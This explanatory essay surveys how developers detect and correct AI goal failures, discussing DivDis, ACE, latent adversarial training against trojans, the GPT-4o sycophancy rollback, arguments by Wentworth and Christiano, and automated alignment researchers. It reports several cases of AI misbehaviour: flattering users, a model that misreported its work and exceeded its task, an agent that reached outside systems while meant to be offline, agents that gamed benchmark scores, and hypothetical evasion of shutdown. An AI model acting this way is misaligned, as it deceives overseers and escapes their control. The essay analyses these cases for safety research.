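An agent that only moves right gets the coin in over half the levels because the coin is often in its path. The agent trained on the chosen reward improved on this by 16.2 percentage points and sometimes turned back for a coin it had passed. It still missed the coin in 28% of levels, and the test covered only one game. The paper treats ACE as proprietary and doesn't describe how it works. Aligned AI, which owns ACE, employs two of the paper's authors.

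Pursuing the average of both rewards is attractive because nobody has to choose between them. This works in CoinRun, where an agent can get the coin and then run to the end. When the two goals conflict, as telling the truth and pleasing a mistaken rater do, averaging only produces a compromise.

### What the choice still depends on

DivDis and ACE don't require anyone to describe the proxy before training. They rely on information from new examples, which is consistent with Lin and colleagues' proof that inputs and labels alone aren't enough to identify the proxy. But someone has to collect examples in which the proxy fails, which is difficult if the relevant change hasn't happened yet. For example, photographs from next year's archive would help with the watermark only if the archive had stopped adding it to most waterbird photographs.

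These methods also depend on how often the features disagree in the new examples. Suppose bird and background conflict in 10% of the unlabelled pictures, and both kinds of bird and background are equally common. If one head correctly learned the bird and the other the background, they would agree 90% of the time and have a mutual information of about 0.53 bits. DivDis penalises mutual information, so training pushes the heads to disagree on pictures where bird and background match. If the features conflict in half of the pictures, the correct pair has zero mutual information, so DivDis doesn't penalise it.

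Daniels, Armstrong and colleagues (2025), in *ACE and Diverse Generalization via Selective Disagreement*, tested six image and text data sets and confirmed this dependence. DivDis did best when the features conflicted in 50% of the new examples. D-BAT, a related method from *Agree to Disagree* (2022) that trains its models to disagree as much as possible, did best when the features conflicted in every example. Both methods got worse as the conflict rate moved away from these values.

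In the 2025 paper's version of ACE, the designer supplies a minimum rate of conflict. ACE selects that share of the new examples, choosing the ones on which the heads are already most likely to disagree, and trains the heads to disagree more confidently on those examples only. With a minimum of 10%, ACE beat the other methods when the true rate was 10%. With a minimum of 50%, it did best at true rates of 50% and above but poorly below that. Daniels and colleagues report that a designer can estimate the rate from the loss on held-out examples, without labels.

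Someone also has to choose the number of hypotheses. If the training data fit a bird rule, a background rule and a watermark rule, two heads might learn the background and the watermark, and neither would recognise birds. Labelling more pictures would not help, because the labels would only help choose between the existing heads. Adding heads makes it more likely that one learns the bird rule, but ACE sorts disagreements by each head's answer, and the number of combinations grows quickly. With two possible answers, $k$ heads can disagree in $2^k-2$ ways, which is 2 for two heads, 6 for three and 1,022 for ten.

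Early evidence from language models is encouraging. Daniels and colleagues tested ACE on a measurement tampering benchmark, where a model has to distinguish real successes from cases in which only the measurements look successful. ACE was competitive with existing methods even though it did not use the untrusted measurements. The task resembles the fake diamond problem, where the camera shows the same thing either way. In a real vault, though, someone would still have to know which hypothesis tracked the diamond.

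### Disturbing the network from inside

A developer may have no example of the failure, with or without a label. *Latent adversarial training* tries to produce the internal conditions for a failure without finding an input that causes it. Casper, Schulze and colleagues (2024), in *Defending Against Unforeseen Failure Modes with Latent Adversarial Training*, build on ordinary adversarial training, which makes small harmful changes to an input and trains the network to give the right answer anyway. The latent version changes the network's activations, the numbers that its hidden layers pass on:

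$$\min_{f,\,g}\sum_i\;\max_{\lVert\delta_i\rVert\le r}\;\mathcal L\big(g(f(x_i)+\delta_i),\,y_i\big)$$

The early layers $f$ turn an input $x_i$ into activations, and the later layers $g$ turn these into an answer. The adversary adds to the activations the change $\delta_i$, of size at most $r$, that most increases the loss $\mathcal L$ against the correct label $y_i$. Training then adjusts the whole network to reduce this loss.

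Hidden layers represent concepts more compactly than pixels or words do, so a small change to their activations might trigger a faulty rule that no one could find by trying inputs. Some of these changes correspond to no real input. Training against them can therefore cover more than a search over inputs, but it can also target failures that would never happen.

To test this, Casper and colleagues planted *trojans*, hidden rules that make a network misbehave when its input contains a particular trigger. They then trained the network further on clean data without the triggers. For an image classifier, they measured the area under the curve of best trade-offs between ordinary accuracy and robustness. The latent version improved this area by 68% more than ordinary adversarial training did, both for 18 kinds of attack absent from training and for trojans triggered by a pasted patch.

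The advantage was only 1.5% for trojans triggered by a natural feature of the image. Of the three kinds of trojan, these are the most similar to a learned shortcut, so the most impressive results come from the less relevant tests. The advantages in a text classifier were about 1%.

In the language model Llama-2-7b-chat, latent adversarial training removed trojans better than ordinary adversarial training when further training used one set of conversations, but worse when it used another set on the same trojans. Under some settings, both methods made the trojans more entrenched. Ordinary adversarial training also made most versions of the image classifier more vulnerable to new kinds of attack.

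A simple case shows why a learned shortcut might survive. Suppose the adversary changes the input to a linear last layer with weights $w$. The worst change of size $r$ lowers the margin by $r\lVert w\rVert$, whichever features the layer relies on. Let $w$ have length 1, and let the bird and the watermark each contribute an activation of size 1 that always agrees with the label. A layer that uses only the bird has a margin of 1, while one that uses both equally has a margin of $\sqrt2\approx1.41$. The adversary lowers both margins by the same $r$, so training favors keeping the watermark. Changes to earlier layers are more complicated, but the method has no general way to identify which internal concept should matter.

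Casper and colleagues also report that results were sensitive to the choice of layer, and that they had no principled way to choose the size of the changes. They picked the layer by trying several and comparing ordinary accuracy and robustness. Measuring robustness requires some known failures to test against, so a method that trains without examples of failure may still need them to choose its settings, much as JTT needs group labels.

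*Latent Adversarial Training Improves the Representation of Refusal* (2025) describes a later, targeted version of the method, in which the adversary aims its changes at particular harmful behaviours. Targeting may work better against behaviour that developers already want to prevent, but they have to specify that behaviour first.

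## Correcting failures one at a time as they appear

Suppose a developer had trained the CoinRun agent without noticing that the coin never moved. The first time a coin appeared in the middle of a level, the agent would have run past it. The developer could then have checked where the coins had been in training, added levels with the coin elsewhere and retrained. The last reply to premise 4 is that, as in most engineering, developers don't have to foresee a proxy if they can notice each failure, work out its cause and retrain.

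Correcting failures one at a time works only if people notice the failures and can recover from the damage the early ones do. Developers must also identify each cause correctly, make repairs that hold in situations other than the ones that prompted them, and do so faster than new failures appear. These conditions are easy to meet in CoinRun, where a missed coin is obvious and harmless, and placing coins at random breaks every proxy that depends on their position. They are harder to meet with a system that millions of people use.

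### A flattering update

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model in ChatGPT. According to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT-4o*, 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week. The new version was *sycophantic*, meaning it tried too hard to please. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse.

According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the company finished releasing the update on a Friday and had concluded by Sunday that something was wrong. That night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives before a conversation. On Monday it began restoring the previous version of the model, which took about a day. People noticed this failure quickly, and OpenAI could reverse it. OpenAI acknowledges that such behaviour can raise concerns about mental health but doesn't estimate how many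 people it harmed.

OpenAI staff had already been discussing the risk of sycophancy in GPT-4o for a while, and the company's written guidelines for its models discourage it, but none of the tests before release measured it. The standard evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version. Some expert testers said its behaviour "felt" slightly off, but OpenAI released it because of the users' response. The trial was poorly suited to catching sycophancy, since people who enjoy flattery will tend to rate it highly.

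OpenAI's tentative diagnosis was that several changes in the update had together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The changes, which included a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, had each looked beneficial alone. This resembles the masking effect in image classifiers, where removing one cue exposes reliance on another. If the ratings did reward flattery, this was specification gaming rather than goal misgeneralization.

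OpenAI could end the episode without a correct diagnosis because it could restore an earlier version. That works when an update introduces the fault, but not when every earlier version shares the learned goal. To prevent a repeat, OpenAI said it would add tests for sycophancy to its release process and treat problems with a model's behaviour as grounds for blocking a launch.

### Failures that stay hidden

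John Wentworth, an alignment researcher, sets out the main objections to relying on trial and error in *Worlds Where Iterative Design Fails* (2022). The two already familiar ones are that a sudden jump in capability could leave no room for a second attempt, and that a system could behave well to deceive its developers. Wentworth concentrates on simpler problems that can arise without either.

Wentworth imagines an executive who pays programmers to reduce the number of error messages on a dashboard. The programmers can fix the errors or make the software fail silently, and over time the dashboard looks better while customers' problems go undetected. He thinks reinforcement learning from human feedback, which trains a model to produce answers that people rate highly, creates the same incentive. The training corrects the faults that raters notice and favours the ones they systematically overlook.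 This can happen even if the model isn't very capable and doesn't intend to hide anything. Each round of correction could then leave faults that are harder to see than the last.

The GPT-4o episode supports part of this argument. User ratings probably encouraged the model's flattery, and the users in the trial approved of the result. But the flattery was obvious within days of release, so training on approval had not hidden it from everyone. Flattery may be unusually easy to spot, though, especially in someone else's conversation.

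In another of Wentworth's examples, an AI system designs a cheap fusion generator for home use. The generator works as advertised, but nobody asks whether it would be easy to turn into a bomb, and running it in a garage would never prompt them to ask. The AI system could warn people, but they might not be able to judge the warning. If one adviser told a medieval lord who had never heard of gunpowder that a strange powder would explode, and another told him it was for seeing distant places, he would have little reason to believe the first over the second.

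Feedback can also come too late. Leaded petrol made engines run more smoothly, and its harm to people appeared only after decades of widespread use. The carton watermark in ImageNet is a machine learning example in which the delay did little damage. The watermark drew little comment for years because the standard test pictures of cartons didn't have it, so relying on it had little effect on the scores researchers watched.

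Wentworth mainly argues that researchers should concentrate on the cases trial and error can't solve, since people will probably solve the rest anyway. That may be good advice, but it leaves open how common those cases are, and they don't include proxies that cause frequent and obvious trouble.

### How many clean tests are enough

Some failures escape notice only because they are rare. Suppose a system fails with probability $p$ each time someone uses it. The chance of seeing no failures in $n$ independent tests is $(1-p)^n$. The 95% upper bound on $p$ is the value at which this chance falls to 5%:

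$$(1-p)^n=0.05\quad\Rightarrow\quad p=1-0.05^{1/n}\approx\frac{-\ln 0.05}{n}\approx\frac{3}{n}$$

After 100,000 tests without a failure, the upper bound on the failure rate is 3 in 100,000. If people use the system ten million times a day, that bound allows anywhere from zero to 300 failures a day. Lowering it to one failure a day would take 30 million tests without a failure.

The same arithmetic applies to checking a repair. If a model failed once in 10,000 uses before retraining, developers would need about 30,000 tests without a failure to be 95% confident that the rate had fallen at all. If they know what triggers the failure, they can test that trigger directly and need far fewer tests, which is one reason a correct diagnosis matters.

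The calculation assumes that the tests are independent. If the developers ran 1,000 scenarios 100 times each to get the 100,000 tests, and the scenario alone determines whether the system fails, there are effectively 1,000 tests. The bound is then 0.3%, and the system could fail 30,000 times a day.

The tests also have to resemble deployment. Suppose a system is used 10 million times a day, and one use in 1,000 involves a new tool that no test included. If the system always fails with that tool, it will fail 10,000 times a day, however many tests it passed. A system that can recognise tests may also behave differently in them, which makes the results even weaker evidence of how it will behave in deployment.

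Ordinary use can reveal failures that testing misses. At a rate of one failure in a million uses, 100,000 tests would probably find nothing, but ten million uses a day would produce about ten failures a day. If one in 100 affected people recognised and reported the problem, the developers would receive a report about every ten days, after about 100 failures. That many failures may be tolerable when each is a bad restaurant booking, but not when a single one could shut down a hospital.

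### Whether small failures come first

Paul Christiano, who co-wrote *Eliciting latent knowledge*, is more hopeful about learning from early failures. *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* (2022) is his reply to Eliezer Yudkowsky, a prominent writer on the dangers of AI. Christiano accepts that people must succeed on the first attempt where failure could be irreversible, but he thinks they can learn something from earlier experiments and failures.

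He thinks less capable systems will come first and show much of what they can do, because training rewards impressive results and discourages systems from hiding their abilities. Developers also keep training as capability increases, so a system's early lessons don't have to generalize across one very large increase in capability. If he is right, there should be many failures small enough to survive and similar enough to later ones to be informative.

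Christiano also identifies a weakness in relying on early failures. Companies can probably build valuable products without solving alignment, so nothing will force them to solve it before it is too late. It will also be unclear which early failures are good guides to later ones, so a developer could learn the wrong lesson from a real warning.

In *Worlds Where Iterative Design Succeeds?* (2025), Max Harms considers a very careful team that starts with a system of roughly human ability. The system is mostly *corrigible*, meaning that it lets people correct it or shut it down, and the team tries to make it fully corrigible. Harms gives the team a 75% chance of avoiding disaster from sudden jumps in capability, 50% from deception and 30% from confusion about what corrigibility is. Multiplying these, which treats the three risks as independent, gives about an 11% chance of avoiding disaster from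 all three. Harms describes this as thinking out loud. He agrees with Wentworth that failure is likely, but not that it is certain.

Much of the disagreement between Harms and a commenter is about what good behaviour reveals. Harms compares the problem to studying a beaver. To test whether beavers build dams to stop the sound of running water, someone can play that sound through a loudspeaker and see whether a beaver tries to dam the speaker. The commenter objects that training can select only for behaviour that looks corrigible, and that corrigibility may be easier to fake than to achieve. The commenter adds that people who measure a proxy for something hidden are often badly wrong about how the two are related.

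The loudspeaker could give good evidence about a beaver because it creates a distinguishing situation. But nobody would use a loudspeaker without first guessing that the sound mattered. When nobody has guessed the goal, good behaviour in other tests is weaker evidence, because the proxy and the intended goal may agree in all of them.

### Patches and their neighbours

Even when a failure is visible and harmless, correcting it may only replace it with another. Yudkowsky calls this the *nearest unblocked strategy* problem. The article *Nearest unblocked strategy* on Arbital, a reference site about AI alignment, illustrates the problem with a system whose goal is human happiness. At first the system tells jokes and takes out the rubbish. As it becomes more capable, it finds that giving people heroin would produce more happiness.

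The programmers penalise heroin, so the system switches to cocaine. They ban every drug on the official list, so it plans to invent a new one. Later it considers paying people to administer drugs, then advertising the drugs. Each patch seems to work until the system becomes capable enough to find another way around it.

Round $i$ starts with a goal $U_i$, and the programmers add a penalty $P_i$ to get $U_{i+1}=U_i+P_i$. Suppose that heroin scores 100 under the original goal, cocaine 98 and jokes 10. A penalty of 100 on heroin brings its score down to zero, which leaves cocaine as the best option. The system loses only two points by switching to cocaine, but would lose 90 by going back to jokes.

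The argument applies only when a system searches for whatever best achieves its goal, there are too many options to list, and the goal leaves out some of what people value. It doesn't apply to noughts and crosses, where a programmer can check every square and a ban on the centre therefore leaves no near-copy of it. Nor does it apply to chess, where a program may face countless positions but the definition of winning is exact.

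A second problem, described in Arbital's *Patch resistance*, is that a system with the wrong goal may have reason to evade a shutdown button, because almost any goal is easier to achieve if nobody switches the system off. If the programmers forbid it to delete the shutdown code, it could write another program that restarts the system after a shutdown. Yudkowsky also expects a repair that works at one level of capability to break at a much higher one.

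He doesn't claim that such problems are unsolvable. Early AI researchers wrote more and more special rules for cases such as a burglar alarm that an earthquake might also set off. Researchers stopped adding these rules when they had a better concept, the causal model, which handles such cases together because it represents how the burglar, the earthquake and the alarm are connected.

In the nearest-unblocked-strategy problem, a single underlying goal, rather than a set of uncovered shortcuts, produces a series of bad behaviours, and each repair targets one behaviour without changing the goal. In CoinRun, penalising an agent for touching the right-hand wall might teach it to stop one step short, whereas moving the coin makes running right an unreliable way to earn the reward. A developer who reacts to failures therefore has to identify the goal causing them, which may be as hard after the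 first failure as it was before.

In the discussion below Yudkowsky's article, Christiano agrees that combining an explicit goal with penalties looks hopeless, and he therefore expects that sensible developers won't build such systems. Developers do mostly train today's language models on examples and ratings rather than on an explicit goal with penalties, so the story about heroin doesn't describe these models directly. A model could still learn to avoid the examples in its retraining data and keep doing something similar. Researchers would need experiments to find out how far a repair extends beyond those examples.

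### Ten failures with names

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026) provide the best recent evidence in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*. They used the AI model Claude Opus 4.8 to run automated researchers, each trying to correct one of ten failures in a small language model. The failures included deception, sycophancy and reward hacking (exploiting a proxy for what the user wants).

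Five automated researchers worked in parallel on each failure. They read the literature, proposed a training method, ran it for about half an hour on one processor and shared the score with the others. The score combined three to five benchmarks using a geometric mean, so a method had to improve every benchmark to score above zero. A monitor rejected methods that used benchmark data or copied answers from a stronger model, and the researchers excluded those that significantly reduced general capability.

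For all ten failures, the leading method also improved results on a benchmark the automated researchers had never seen. Anthropic, where some of the work took place, says the automated researchers closed between 26% and 96% of the gap to a perfect safety score. On the seven failures where experienced human researchers proposed methods, the automated researchers beat the best human proposal after an average of 6.4 hours. The comparison was uneven because the humans could not revise their proposals, while the automated researchers had roughly 150 scored attempts.

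These repairs generalized beyond the tests used to develop them, which is some evidence against the strongest form of the patching objection. But when the automated researchers worked on only one benchmark, the improvement did not generalize. Developing a repair that generalizes seems to require several different measures of the failure, and a developer who has just seen a failure for the first time may have only one example.

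The methods also worked on models up to 4.7 times larger, but Chen and colleagues applied each method afresh to those models instead of repairing a model and then making it more capable. They did not test whether the gains survive extensive reinforcement learning on other tasks, so Yudkowsky's concern about rising capability remains open.

They also warn that correcting one failure can worsen another, just as removing one shortcut can worsen another in image classifiers. In a further experiment, they had Claude Sonnet 5 try to correct all ten failures together in an early version of the more capable Opus 4.8, rejecting any method that made one significantly worse. In about 60 hours, it closed 65% of the gap using some 2,400 training examples, compared with 72% for the released model. This check covered only the ten measured failures, so a method that made the model worse in some other way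 could have passed.

Chen and colleagues chose all ten failures in advance and had benchmarks for them. In *A3*, Zhang, Sleight and Benton (2026) had already used an automated agent to reduce known problems such as sycophancy and political bias. The newer study shows that repair can be fast once someone has described a failure well enough to measure it. Chen and colleagues say that without a benchmark, the automated researchers have nothing to improve.

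Chen and colleagues suggest several ways to narrow this gap, such as training a model to predict new failures from those of earlier generations. They also suggest a tool that turns a few examples of a new failure into a full evaluation, which would help most just after somebody notices something odd. Even so, some failures may appear only when an agent works for days. Experiments on these would take much longer than half an hour, and Chen and colleagues worry that alignment could then improve more slowly than capability.

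### Catching a failure before release

In September 2026, OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. The model was reportedly more deceptive than its predecessor in internal tests (Rai, *OpenAI shelves next-gen GPT-6.1 Astra model release over safety concerns*, 2026). It sometimes misreported what it had done, or went beyond its authorised task without checking first. It also reportedly did worse than the previous version on two safety evaluations (Free Press Journal, *'More Deceptive Than Predecessor'*, 2026).

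Here the tests worked as they should, and OpenAI acted on the results before the public used the model. This is a clear improvement on the GPT-4o episode, where testers' doubts did not stop the release. But the tests looked for kinds of failure that OpenAI already knew about. Its agents had broken into Hugging Face in July, so it had strong reason to check whether a model stayed within its task. If that incident informed the tests, OpenAI was learning from a failure, but only after it had harmed another company.

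Finding the problem also didn't fix it. Mint's *OpenAI pauses GPT-6.1 Astra release over safety concerns* (2026) reports that the model had improved in another way, by slacking off less when a task became difficult. OpenAI faced a trade-off between making the model persistent and keeping it within its authorised limits. Training that discourages giving up could plausibly also discourage stopping to ask permission.

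Mint also describes a training incident on 20 September involving a different OpenAI model. An agent that should have worked offline found a way to reach a public chatbot. A monitoring system flagged this after 15 minutes, and OpenAI stopped the run about two and a half hours later. OpenAI responded much faster than it had to the flattering GPT-4o, but an agent with access to outside systems can do a lot in that time.

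### A failure that surprised its researchers

The GPT-4o episode, the study of ten failures and the tests of GPT-6.1 Astra all involved kinds of failure that people had already named. These cases therefore show how well developers can measure and correct known problems, but they are weaker evidence about goals nobody has considered.

Cheating by automated researchers comes closer to an unforeseen failure. In an earlier experiment, Anthropic had such agents look for ways to train strong models under weaker supervision, and the agents gamed the scoring in ways the researchers had not anticipated. Anthropic also reports learning that Claude could cheat by extracting test answers through a remote interface and by selecting its best results. For the study of ten failures, the researchers used Opus 4.8, which also ran the automated researchers, to check the records of about 1,600 attempts for signs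 of cheating.

It found 39 cases. In most of them, the agent had resubmitted an unchanged method, hoping to score higher by chance. In others, the agent had imitated a benchmark's format or disguised a forbidden plan. None of the 39 became a reported result. Having seen a failure they did not expect, developers could look for similar ones the next time.

However, the conditions were unusually favourable. The agents left complete records, often including their reasons for cheating, and the immediate harm was a misleading score. Chen and colleagues say their agents weren't trying hard to avoid detection. Some of the methods were new, but gaming a score was a familiar category, so a monitor could look for cheating without a list of every way to do it. If a goal fits no familiar category, someone would first have to recognise the behaviour as a failure.
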